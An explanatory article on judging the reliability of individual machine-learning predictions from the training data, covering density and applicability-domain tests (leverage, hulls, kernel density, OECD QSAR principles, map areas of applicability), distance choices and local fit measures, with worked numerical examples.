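# Judging the reliability of a single model prediction from its training data

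## Average accuracy and the reliability of one prediction

A predictive model uses the description of a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a patient has a tumour, or how strong a batch of concrete will be. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes and usually report its quality as one average figure, such as 95% accuracy. But someone using the model on a single case wants to know whether to rely on that one prediction. Researchers call this the problem of pointwise reliability. One family of methods addresses it by comparing the new case with the past cases used to build the model.

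The training set consists of past cases, each with some input values (such as income, age or laboratory results) and a true outcome, called the label. The query is a new case whose outcome nobody knows yet. A loss function measures the error in each prediction, for example as 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, or as the squared difference between the predicted and true values when the outcome is a quantity. Training is a search for the model with the smallest total loss on the training set. A flexible model can get that loss close to zero by memorising the labels, so developers keep some labelled cases out of training as a held-out test set. Accuracy is the share of these test cases that the model gets right. A reliability score, by contrast, is a number for a single prediction, used to rank it against others by how likely it is to be right.

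### What an average leaves out

The guarantees of learning theory are about averages too, as Shahbazi and Asudeh (2024), in *Reliability evaluation of individual predictions*, point out. Write E(h) for the expected loss of the trained model h on a random case from the population behind the training set, and E(best) for the lowest expected loss that any model of the same kind could reach. A typical guarantee has the form

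P[E(h) − E(best) > ε] ≤ δ

With enough training cases, the chance that the model's loss exceeds the best loss by more than ε is at most δ. Both losses are averages over all possible queries, and no individual query appears in the formula. A "no free lunch" theorem shows that no fixed number of training cases is enough for every population, whatever the learning method.

Suppose a model is 99% accurate on 90% of cases and 60% accurate on the other, more difficult 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951, or 95.1%, and about four fifths of its errors are on the difficult cases. A larger test set measures overall accuracy more precisely, reducing the margin of error from roughly ±1.3 percentage points with 1,000 cases to almost zero with a million, but a user whose query is one of the difficult cases still has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer.

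Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020) note in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* that the Framingham score, a standard estimate of heart-disease risk, is accurate overall but may understate the risk of early atherosclerosis in some women. They studied the GRACE score, which estimates the risk of death within six months of a heart attack or similar event. For each patient, they compared the GRACE prediction with that of a second model derived from the same training data, and took strong disagreement as a sign that the data could not support a firm answer. In the 1% of patients with the strongest disagreement, GRACE underestimated the risk of death and was much worse at distinguishing patients who would die from those who would survive.

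### Four queries and two reasons for doubt

Shahbazi and Asudeh use a small artificial example to show what can go wrong with a single query. Each case has two inputs and belongs to class +1 or −1. The inputs rise and fall together, so the training cases form a long diagonal cloud. The true boundary between the classes is a circle, with −1 inside and +1 outside, but the model has learned a line and predicts +1 above it and −1 below. The line and the circle mostly agree within the cloud, and accuracy on the test set is above 90%.

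They then pick out four queries. Query q2 lies deep in the cloud and all its neighbours are labelled +1, so there is good reason to accept the model's prediction of +1. Query q4 is also in a crowded part of the cloud, but its neighbours have mixed labels, so the model's prediction of −1 deserves less trust. Queries q1 and q3 are both far from the cloud. For each, the model predicts the label shared by all the nearest training cases, which is −1 for q1 and +1 for q3, but only the prediction for q3 is correct.

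The first reason to doubt a prediction is that the training set has too few cases like the query. A density test checks for this, typically by measuring how far the query is from its neighbourhood, the k training cases closest to it under a chosen distance. The second reason is label disagreement, a wide spread of true outcomes within the neighbourhood. Shahbazi and Asudeh define a weak warning, which applies when either problem is present, and a strong warning, which requires both.

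These two checks do not distinguish q1 from q3. Both points are remote, both have unanimous neighbours, and the model agrees with the neighbours in both cases. Shahbazi and Asudeh attribute the correct prediction at q3 to luck, which seems right. A density test therefore cannot catch the error at q1 without also flagging q3, and anyone who later counts errors will record that second flag as a false alarm. For this reason, a low score should be read as "unsupported" more than as "wrong".

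### The origin of the two tests

Label disagreement does not depend on what the model does. An older idea is to check the model's own errors near the query. *Using radial basis functions to approximate a function and its error bounds* (Leonard, Kramer and Ungar, 1992) presented the validity index network, a neural network that flagged both poor local fit and extrapolation, meaning predictions outside the region of the training data. Their patent, *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check* (Kramer, Leonard and Ungar, first filed in September 1991), explains their reasoning more fully. In it, they complain that ordinary networks give no signal when they extrapolate, and that developers judge fit by a global error figure. Because training cases are unevenly spread and noise varies from place to place, a region of poor fit may barely affect that figure.

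Their design starts from a radial basis function network, in which each internal unit is centred on a cluster of training cases and responds strongly only to nearby inputs. They calculate a data density for each unit, which is the number of training cases it effectively covers divided by the volume of its region. At a query, the network averages these densities, giving most weight to the units that respond most, and an average below a threshold indicates extrapolation. A second output averages cross-validation errors in the same way to produce an error band. To get these errors, the inventors trained many networks, each with a different slice of the data left out, and recorded the error on every case from the network trained without it.

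In one trial, the training inputs ran from −1 to 1, and the density output signalled extrapolation below −1.1 and above 0.99. The inventors then made the noise increase from left to right while keeping the inputs the same. The error band widened to the right, but the density output hardly changed because it depends only on the inputs. The density output does detect extrapolation, which the error band misses.

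Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1993) takes up the first half of the idea, relating the novelty of an input to the reliability of the output. The current names came later. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, credit the 1992 work with a density criterion and a local fit criterion. Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, apply the same two principles to predicting deaths in intensive care. The local fit test checks whether the model makes small errors on the training or held-out cases most similar to the query. It can catch faults that label disagreement misses. For instance, a model too simple for the data may get a whole group of neighbours wrong even though their labels all agree.

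### What a score can be about

People who propose reliability scores do not all try to measure the same thing. Nicora and colleagues want to estimate the probability that the predicted class is correct, and so do Correia, Paredes and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability*. A user would naturally take "reliable" to mean this.

A prediction can also be judged by whether it agrees with the best possible predictor. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) define a trust score as the query's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by its distance to the predicted class. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high score means the model probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true probabilities and always picks the most likely class. They state that this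 does not guarantee that the score will detect wrong answers. Where even the optimal classifier often errs, a high score only means that the model's choice was reasonable.

Schulam and Saria focus on stability, meaning how much a prediction would change if the developers had trained the model on a different sample from the same population.

A prediction can be stable and agree with the best possible predictor, yet still be wrong. Imagine 100 patients with identical records, of whom 70 recover. The best possible predictor answers "recovers" for all of them. A model trained on thousands of such patients gives the same answer, and would still give it if its developers drew a fresh sample, but it is wrong about 30 people. A stable model can also make errors that a better model would avoid. A straight line fitted to cases whose true boundary is a circle will come out nearly the same from one large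 sample to the next, with its mistakes in the same places. Researchers presumably use agreement with the optimum and stability as stand-ins for correctness because they are easier to compute or prove things about.

### Noise and lack of data

The 30 patients illustrate noise in the outcome, because collecting more of the same records would not settle what will happen. This is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, while uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is called epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) is the standard survey of the distinction. Under a useful criterion in *JUCAL* (2026), someone who knew the exact probability of each outcome for cases like the query would have no epistemic uncertainty left, even if those probabilities were 70% and 30%.

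What counts as noise depends on how the problem is described. A further measurement, such as a blood test that separates the 70 from the 30, would make the apparent noise predictable. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly notes that a richer model can resolve what a simpler one has to treat as noise. Query q4's neighbours have mixed labels even though a sharp circle determines every label in that example. The labels are mixed because the neighbourhood straddles the circle, so more cases close to q4 would resolve the uncertainty there. A user cannot tell from label disagreement alone whether the labels are noisy or the nearby cases are too few.

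Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few for the different quantities researchers have used them to describe. Those quantities include a model's present uncertainty, how far new data would reduce it, the scatter of real outcomes, and even how often the model is right. A model's uncertainty describes the probabilities it assigns, and nothing ensures that those probabilities match the world.

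More data does not always reduce a lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. All training cases come from region A, where labels are fair coin flips. The query is in region B, where every label equals one hidden bit. Ten million cases from A leave the query's label at fifty-fifty, but a single case from B would reveal it. In a noisier version, where a small share of the training cases comes from B, the data are almost useless until there are enough to include at least about one case from B. This seems a strong argument for counting the cases near the query and ignoring the total size of the training set.

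### The model's own confidence

Most classifiers already assign a probability to the class they predict, which might serve as a reliability score. Nicora and colleagues give the example of a model that puts a patient's chance of having a tumour at 0.89.

Jiang and colleagues cite two problems with a model's stated probabilities. First, they are often poorly calibrated, so the share of predictions made with 90% confidence that turn out right may be far from 90%. Second, recalibration can correct the numbers, but the usual techniques preserve their order, and some high-confidence predictions may be more likely to be wrong than less confident ones. Nicora and colleagues add that calibration tends to fail when new cases differ from the training data, which is when a warning would be most useful. In logistic regression, for example, the stated probability approaches 0 or 1 as a query moves away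 from the decision boundary, so a query far from every training case can receive a near-certain answer.

A data-centric score uses the training data around the query instead. In the strict sense, it uses nothing from the model. Shahbazi and Asudeh describe their measures as properties of the data set that hold for any model built on it. A strict score therefore cannot inherit a model's overconfidence, but if two models give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no query, both receive the same score even though one must be wrong. In the broad sense, data-centric scores also use the model's behaviour on the nearby data. Examples are the local fit test and the method of Schulam and Saria, which uses the model's internal gradients. The trust score is a mild case because it uses only the model's predicted class.

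Data-centric scores also have weaknesses. They need a sensible measure of similarity. Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score outperformed model confidence when cases had a small or moderate number of input features, but did less well on high-dimensional cases, where the result depended on how distances were computed. Many scores also require access to the training data, and Myers and colleagues point out that a hospital using someone else's risk model often won't have it. Shahbazi and Asudeh recommend their measures as an addition to model-based methods, which is probably the right way to use them.

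### Scoring the scores

To judge a reliability score, researchers collect predictions whose outcomes are known, rank them by the score, and check where the errors fall. Suppose two of ten predictions are wrong, and they rank least and third-least reliable. A user who sets aside the three lowest-ranked predictions avoids both errors and keeps the remaining seven. The share kept, here 70%, is called the acceptance rate, and passing the ones set aside to a person or another process is called deferral.

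| Predictions set aside | Acceptance rate | Errors among accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 1 | 90% | 1 of 9 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 0 of 7 | 0% |

Setting aside the second prediction makes things slightly worse, because that prediction was right. The third removes the last error.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the whole ranking in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction ranks as less reliable than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Here, the two wrong and eight right predictions form 16 pairs. One wrong prediction ranks below all eight right ones and the other ranks below seven, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. A random ranking would average 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

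AUROC does not account for how common errors are. If each of the eight right predictions is replaced with ten copies of itself, AUROC is still 15/16, but the error rate before any deferral drops from 20% to 2.4%, and the user must now set aside 12 predictions to remove both errors. AUROC also requires each prediction to be classed as right or wrong. When the outcome is a quantity, someone has to choose a tolerance. Schulam and Saria computed AUROC over a range of tolerances, because a score that is good at finding very large errors may be poor at finding moderate ones.

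## Whether the training data contain similar cases

A density test needs a measure of how far a query lies from the training cases, and a limit beyond which that distance is too great. For linear regression, leverage provides both. More flexible models can follow curves and jumps, so unlike a straight line, they need training cases close to each query. Researchers have devised other measures for these models.

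### Leverage

Suppose a developer fits a straight line by least squares to n training cases with a single input. The leverage of a query at x is

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average training input and the sum runs over the training cases. If the training inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their average is 3 and the sum is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. A query at 3 has leverage 1/5 = 0.2, and a query at 10 has leverage 0.2 + 49/10 = 5.1.

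These numbers have an exact meaning if the true relation is a straight line and outcomes scatter around it with the same variance σ² everywhere. A different sample would have given a slightly different line, and this uncertainty adds h(x)σ² to the variance of the prediction error. The total variance is σ²(1 + h(x)), which is 1.2σ² at 3 and 6.1σ² at 10. The typical error at 10 is therefore a little more than twice that at 3.

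With several inputs the formula becomes h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where X is the table of training inputs with an added column of ones, and x is the query's row in the same format. The leverages of the n training cases add up to p, the number of inputs plus one, so their average is p/n. The usual warning threshold is three times the average, or 3p/n. Here it is 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, and the query at 10 is far above it. A query at 6 has leverage 1.1, which is below the threshold even though the query lies outside the training range.

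OECD (2007) guidance on chemical models illustrates leverage with a model of toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish. The model has one input and 86 training chemicals, which puts the warning line at 0.07. Six of the training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals have leverage above that line.

Leverage measures distance from the centre of the training data, where there may be no cases. If the training inputs are 1, 2, 8 and 9, a query at 5 gets the lowest possible leverage, 0.25, although the nearest training case is 3 units away. Low leverage is appropriate here if the true relationship is a straight line, because the cases on both sides determine the line's height in the middle. But a decision tree or neural network could predict almost anything in the gap.

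### Hulls and ranges

The convex hull of the training data is the smallest region without dents that contains every case. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A query is inside the hull if it equals a weighted average of training cases, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. According to Schulam and Saria, the use of the hull as a safe region for neural networks goes back to Courrieu's work in 1994.

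The hull can also contain large empty areas. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training cases arranged in a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle. A single stray case can also stretch the hull a long way.

It is cheaper to check one feature at a time. Nicora and colleagues first find, for each feature, the training cases at the borders of each class. They then count the features on which the query falls outside those borders and compute

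reliability = 1 − mₓ/m

where mₓ is that count and m is the number of features. With two features, a query outside the borders on one of them scores 0.5, and a query outside on both scores 0. Once the borders are known, the check needs only a few stored numbers per feature and no access to the training records, which is useful when those records are confidential.

Nicora and colleagues acknowledge that their check ignores correlations between features. If the training set covers people aged 1 to 80 with heights from 75 to 195 cm, a two-year-old who is 180 cm tall passes on both features. One remedy in the OECD guidance is to replace the features with their principal components, new axes along which the data are uncorrelated.

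Range checks can also be too strict. If a new case comes from the same population as n training cases, its value on any one feature lies within the training range with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 98% for 100 training cases. With 100 independent features, it has only about a 14% chance of lying within all the ranges. The convex hull fits inside those ranges, so it excludes even more cases from the same population. A score that counts the features outside their training ranges is less strict, since such a case typically falls outside only about two of the 100 ranges.

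Nicora and colleagues trained a model on men's intensive-care records and applied it to both sexes. The boundary check and a local fit test together accepted 44% of the predictions for women and 47% of those for men. These rates were similar presumably because most of the women's measurements were within the ranges found in men, so checking the inputs can fail to reveal that a group is missing from the training data.

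### Neighbours and kernels

The k-th neighbour distance is the distance from the query to the k-th closest training case. It requires no assumption about the shape of the data, so it still works when the cases form a ring or have gaps between them. The result depends on k. If the training inputs are 1 to 5 plus a stray case at 20, queries at 6 and 19 are both 1 unit from their nearest neighbour. With k = 3, the distances are 3 and 15, which separates the query at the edge of the main group from the one near only the stray case. If k is too large, though, queries that belong to small but genuine groups also get large distances. For example, if the training set has only four patients with a rare disease, the ten nearest neighbours of a new patient with that disease will include people without it.

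Kernel density estimation fixes the radius and adds up the training cases within it, giving closer ones more weight. The estimated density at x is

f(x) = (1 / (n·bᵐ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/b)

where b is the radius, called the bandwidth, and K is a bump-shaped function called the kernel. Schultz and colleagues use the Epanechnikov kernel, which is proportional to 1 − u² up to a distance of one bandwidth (u = 1) and zero beyond it. They turn the density into a dissimilarity score between 0 and 1:

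d(x) = 1 − f(x) / (the highest f at any training case)

For training inputs 1 to 5 and a bandwidth of 2, the measures compare as follows.

| Query | Leverage | Inside the hull | Third-neighbour distance | Kernel dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.1 | no | 3 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 1.8 | no | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | no | 7 | 1 |

A query at 7 already gets the maximum kernel score, so a query at 1,000 would get the same score. A kernel that never reaches zero, such as the Gaussian, would still give such queries different scores. The choice of bandwidth matters more than the choice of kernel. A bandwidth that is too small makes ordinary spaces between neighbours look like gaps, and one that is too large hides real gaps. Schultz and colleagues set the bandwidth automatically from the distances between training cases.

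### A formal requirement in chemistry

Quantitative structure–activity relationship models, or QSARs, predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. Regulators may consider these predictions when assessing a substance, so chemists had a practical reason to define where the models work. In November 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for validating QSARs for regulatory use. A model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of performance and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation. The OECD justified the principle about the domain of applicability by pointing out that QSARs are simplifications that give reliable predictions only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms of action.

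The applicability domain therefore covers more than the range of numerical inputs. The 2007 guidance describes four successive checks. The substance's physical and chemical properties must fall within the model's range, and its structure must resemble chemicals that the model predicted correctly. It must also contain the reactive groups thought to cause the effect. The last check is whether the body might convert it into something else. Applying all four checks makes the accepted predictions more reliable but leaves fewer of them. Some software uses a simpler structural check, splitting the molecule into fragments and warning the user if any fragment is absent from the training set.

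At first, the requirement applied to the model, whose developers had to state its domain. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) extended it to each prediction, on the grounds that even a valid model can produce unacceptable results. An assessor now checks that the input is correct, the substance is within the domain, the prediction is reliable and the outcome suits the regulatory purpose. If the substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction. Exceptions need a justification, for example that a laboratory test is technically impossible but the assessment still requires a number. If the substance is near the boundary, the assessor uses the separate reliability check to decide whether to accept the prediction.

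The framework does not prescribe a method for setting the boundary of a model's domain, so developers choose their own. The OECD notes that a narrower domain generally improves measured performance. A developer can therefore make a model look better by excluding difficult chemicals, and an accuracy figure means little unless readers also know what share of the relevant substances the domain covers.

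### The area of applicability of a map

Environmental scientists often take measurements at a limited number of sites, train a model to predict them from climate or satellite data, and use it to map a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, cite a global map of soil nematodes that includes central Africa and north-east Asia, although the training data included no samples from either region. They adapted the chemists' idea to such maps by defining an "area of applicability", where the model's cross-validation error holds on average.

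To calculate the dissimilarity index, the method first scales all inputs to the same spread and multiplies each by its importance in the trained model. The index for a map location is its distance to the nearest training site, measured in these weighted inputs, divided by the average distance between training sites. In one example, a distance of 2.46 and an average of 2.29 give an index of 1.07.

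Meyer and Pebesma derive the limit from the training sites. Cross-validation leaves out one group of sites, called a fold, at a time, so they compute each site's index from its nearest neighbour in a different fold. This gives the distances at which cross-validation has measured the model's error. They set the limit at the 95th percentile of these values.

To check the limit, they needed the true outcome at every location, so they simulated it. They built 81 artificial outcomes from European climate data, sampled between 25 and 100 sites at random, and repeated each combination of outcome and sample size three times, for 972 tests. With the limit set at the 95th percentile, the average difference between the cross-validation error and the true error inside the area was only 0.002.

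In one simulation with 50 sites, the outcome ranged from 0 to 1, and the cross-validation error (root mean square) was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the absolute error, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the disagreement among its trees did not match the pattern of true errors.

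In another simulation, the sites were grouped in 50 tight clusters. Random folds separated sites from neighbours in the same cluster and gave an estimated error of 0.021, which applied only in a small area. Leaving out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039, which applied in a much larger area. The true errors in those two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was about right for its own area. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelking* (2026) likewise finds that cross-validation accuracy matches a map's true accuracy better when predictions are limited to the area where the estimate applies.

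The *waywiser* (2023) software later changed the limit to the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, a common rule for identifying outliers. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) applies the same rule to a forest model for the Carpathian Mountains.

Meyer and Pebesma also recognised that the distance to the nearest site is the same whether that site is isolated or one of many. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues develop a measure to distinguish these cases in *Estimation of local training data point densities* (2025), and *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) implements one by counting the training cases within the limit.

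The simulations favoured the method because the inputs completely determined the outcomes, so most of the error came from missing data. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relation in harder tasks. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) supports that expectation with a model that estimates trade through ports from satellite images. The rank correlation between the dissimilarity index and the error on held-out ports averaged 0.25 over 60 random splits of the US ports into halves, and was positive in 56 of them. The index therefore carries some information about the error, but it would predict the error at a single port poorly.

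The same model was meant for 35 Russian ports, none of which was more dissimilar than the most dissimilar US port. The Russian ports therefore fall within the model's domain, but this is only a reason to expect errors roughly as large as in the US, where the held-out error at the median port was a factor of 2.9.

### Kernel densities for materials

Schultz and colleagues tested whether their kernel score could identify unreliable predictions of material properties. They trained four kinds of model on each of five data sets, four real and one synthetic. The real ones covered the diffusion of impurities in metals, the strength of steels, the effect of radiation on steel, and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting.

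Random splits would have produced few queries far from the training data, so the researchers also grouped similar materials into clusters and left out whole clusters in turn. A data set doesn't show where a model's domain ends, so they tried several definitions. In the most direct one, a prediction was in the domain if its error was smaller than the average deviation of outcomes from their mean, which is roughly the error of a model that always predicts the mean. They then chose the value of d that best separated predictions inside the domain from those outside it. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that were in the domain, recall is the share of in-domain predictions that the test accepted, and the F1 score combines the two. The results for random forests were as follows:

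| Data set | Share of predictions in the domain | Average precision of the ranking | Precision at the chosen limit | Recall at the chosen limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Radiation damage | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Steel strength | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Superconductors | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Average precision summarises the ranking over all possible limits. For an uninformative score, it would equal the share in the second column. The kernel score's average precision exceeded that share by 0.08 to 0.48 in all 20 combinations of data set and model.

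The F1 scores were at least 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations, but when most predictions are good, F1 can be high even if the limit accepts all of them. For radiation damage, steel strength and superconductors, the precision in the table equals the original share of in-domain predictions and recall is 1, so the chosen limit accepted practically everything. The same happened in seven of the 20 combinations, with F1 scores as high as 0.85. A user who wants to avoid errors should therefore set the limit by the precision they need.

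The researchers sorted predictions into ten bins by d and compared the typical error of each bin. In 16 of the 20 combinations, one limit on d perfectly separated the good bins from the bad ones. They acknowledge that choosing the limit on the same bins may have caused overfitting. Averaging also evens out the luck of individual cases, so separating bins is much easier than judging one prediction.

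Another test used chemical knowledge to define the domain. For a model trained on steels, the score marked copper and aluminium alloys as outside the domain almost without error. It worked less well on the diffusion data, where it placed lanthanides closer to the training set than chemists would expect. In that data set, a limit strict enough that 95% of accepted materials came from familiar chemical groups also rejected 80% of the familiar materials.

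Error bars also tended to become less accurate as d increased, though this pattern was less consistent.

### Choosing the distance

Every measure here except leverage and the hull and range checks depends on a choice of distance. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Its first weakness is that it depends on the units of the features. If one loan applicant differs from the query only by 30 years of age and another only by 1,000 euros of income, the second is much further away on the raw numbers. Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation, say 15 years for age and 20,000 euros for income, gives more sensible distances of 2 and 0.05.

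Scaling still gives every feature equal weight, so Meyer and Pebesma weight features by importance. They also note that replacing an input with its logarithm does not change a random forest's predictions but may greatly change the distances. Two people could therefore define different domains for effectively the same model.

Similarity is also harder to measure when the data mix numbers and categories. Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, provide models of 33 material properties with kernel-based domain guidance. They convert categories into numbers by one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column containing 1 for members and 0 for all other cases. This makes all categories equally far apart, even if some are more alike than others.

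Scaling the columns by their standard deviations then makes mismatches in rarer categories count more. A category that covers half the cases has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a mismatch in its column counts as 2 units. For a category that covers 1% of cases, a mismatch counts as about 10 units and can outweigh all other differences. An alternative is Gower's distance, which scores the difference on each feature from 0 to 1 and averages the scores.

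Chemists often compare molecules using the Tanimoto coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many structural fragments two molecules share. The OECD guidance warns that its value depends on how the chemist defines the fragments. Two molecules with a similarity of 0.8 under one definition may not be similar under another.

#### Many dimensions

As the number of features grows, a neighbourhood that holds a fixed share of the data covers more of each feature's range. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds 1% of them needs sides of length 0.01^(1/m), where m is the number of features. That length is 0.10 for 2 features, 0.63 for 10 and 0.955 for 100, which is almost the full range of every feature.

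Distances between cases also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Two random points in a 100-dimensional unit cube are about 4.1 apart on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24. The nearest neighbour is then not much closer than an average case, and small changes in scaling can change which case is nearest.

The standard reply is that real data occupy only part of the cube. Height, weight and shoe size vary together, and 100 measurements may reflect only a few underlying factors. With three effective dimensions, the side of the 1% cube is 0.22 however many columns the table has. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) reports that two widely used satellite data sets describe each patch of land with 64 or 128 numbers but have a far lower effective dimension.

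This reply seems right for redundant features, but each irrelevant feature adds its own random variation to every distance. Schultz and colleagues increased the number of features in their diffusion model from 25 to 1,000, though those beyond the first 25 barely improved its predictions. F1 was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with the larger sets. The loss is modest for so many extra features, but it comes from one data set. It supports their advice to select features before running the test.

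#### Distances inside a neural network

Distance between raw pixel values is a poor measure of similarity for images, because moving an object slightly can change thousands of pixels. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and inputs that are similar for the task should have embeddings that are close together. Schulam and Saria object to Euclidean distance on raw inputs because it ignores this internal representation. Measuring distance between embeddings answers their objection, but the trust score's uneven results on images suggest that the choice of network layer also matters.

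Embeddings can also hide differences. A network can separate dogs from cats without preserving what distinguishes a fox from a dog, so it may place the fox among the dogs. A density test on the embeddings would then classify the fox as similar to the training data.

Benson and colleagues describe the same risk for maps. A number in the embedding might represent deciduous forest in the training region and irrigated cropland elsewhere. Cropland pixels could then lie close to forest pixels, and the area-of-applicability test would miss the change.

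They tried to separate such mixed meanings with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each embedding into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active. They hoped each entry would stand for one recognisable thing, so that forest and cropland would activate different entries. The converted embeddings kept most of the original information, but the area of applicability computed from them was not reliable enough for practical use, so for now a short distance between embeddings is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears.

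### Remote but predictable, close but noisy

Some relations hold far beyond the training data. The OECD guidance gives the example of alcohols, whose narcotic effect changes linearly with molecular weight. A model trained on ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol can predict pentanol, which lies between butanol and hexanol. Octanol is outside the model's domain because it has one more carbon atom than heptanol, although a chemist might well expect the linear relation to continue.

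Leverage shows that more training cases can improve a prediction even outside their range, which a density test misses. If the five training cases at 1 to 5 are replaced with 500 spread over the same five values, the leverage of the query at 10 falls from 5.1 to 0.051. If the relation really is a straight line, the variance of the prediction error is then only 1.051σ², so the prediction is almost as good as one in the middle of the data. But the warning line also falls, from 1.2 to 0.012. The query's leverage is still more than four times that limit, so the leverage test still rejects the prediction.

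The inputs alone cannot show whether that rejection is a mistake. In the aldehydes, another family of chemicals in the OECD guidance, toxicity follows a similar trend up to about ten carbon atoms, after which the mechanism changes and the trend fails. Someone with data only on the shorter molecules would see the same pattern in both families, and a density test would treat them alike. Only knowledge of the mechanism could justify an exception for octanol, and without it caution seems reasonable.

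The opposite problem occurs when training cases are plentiful but their outcomes vary. Under the OECD guidance for biodegradation tests, for example, a deviation of 20% is acceptable when the same laboratory repeats a test. A query identical to a training chemical has a distance of zero, but its next test result could still differ noticeably from the one in the training set.

Similar inputs can also have very different outcomes for chemical reasons. Adding a halogen atom to a simple hydrocarbon chain does not change how the substance harms aquatic life, and simple esters cause harm by the same mechanism. But if the halogen is on the carbon next to an ester's carbonyl group, the molecule becomes reactive and much more toxic. A training set could contain every fragment of such a molecule, spread across many simple esters and halogenated hydrocarbons, but no example of the combination.

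In an extreme case, Schultz and colleagues shuffled the outcomes in their synthetic data, which removed any relation between inputs and outcomes. Many queries were still very similar to the training data by the kernel score. In every bin, including the one with the most similar queries, the model did worse than predicting the average outcome.

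## Whether similar cases agree and the model gets them right

Schultz and colleagues shuffled the outcomes, which no test on the inputs could have revealed. A score that also uses the outcomes of similar cases could have revealed the shuffling. Such a score can measure how much those outcomes differ from each other, how well the model predicts them, or how they compare with the prediction for the query. These checks can give opposite results for the same query, although people often treat them as the same.

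### Three local measures

Briesemeister, Rahnenführer and Kohlbacher (2012), in *No Longer Confidential*, compared three measures on models that predict a quantity. Their CONFIVE score measures label disagreement as the variance of the outcomes among the query's k nearest training cases. Their CONFINE score tests local fit using the model's mean squared error on those same cases. DiffNN, an older measure, is the gap between the model's prediction for the query and the neighbours' average outcome.

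Suppose five neighbours have outcomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the model predicts 11, 19, 31, 39 and 51 for them. The variance of the outcomes is (400 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 400)/5 = 200, but the mean squared error is only 1. The high variance is a reason for doubt under CONFIVE, but the low error is a reason for trust under CONFINE. The outcomes differ because they follow a steep trend, which the model has learned. The table adds two other neighbourhoods.

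| | Steep trend, good fit | Flat outcomes, biased model | Noisy outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' outcomes | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 for all | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Model's predictions for them | 11, 19, 31, 39, 51 | 40 for all | 30 for all |
| Prediction for the query | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Variance of outcomes (CONFIVE) | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Mean squared error (CONFINE) | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Gap from neighbours' average (DiffNN) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

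Only the local error identifies the good fit as the safest of the three. The variance is the same for a trend as for noise, and it does not detect the biased model. DiffNN gives its most favourable score in the noisy neighbourhood, where the average may be the best available prediction but still has a mean error of 12.

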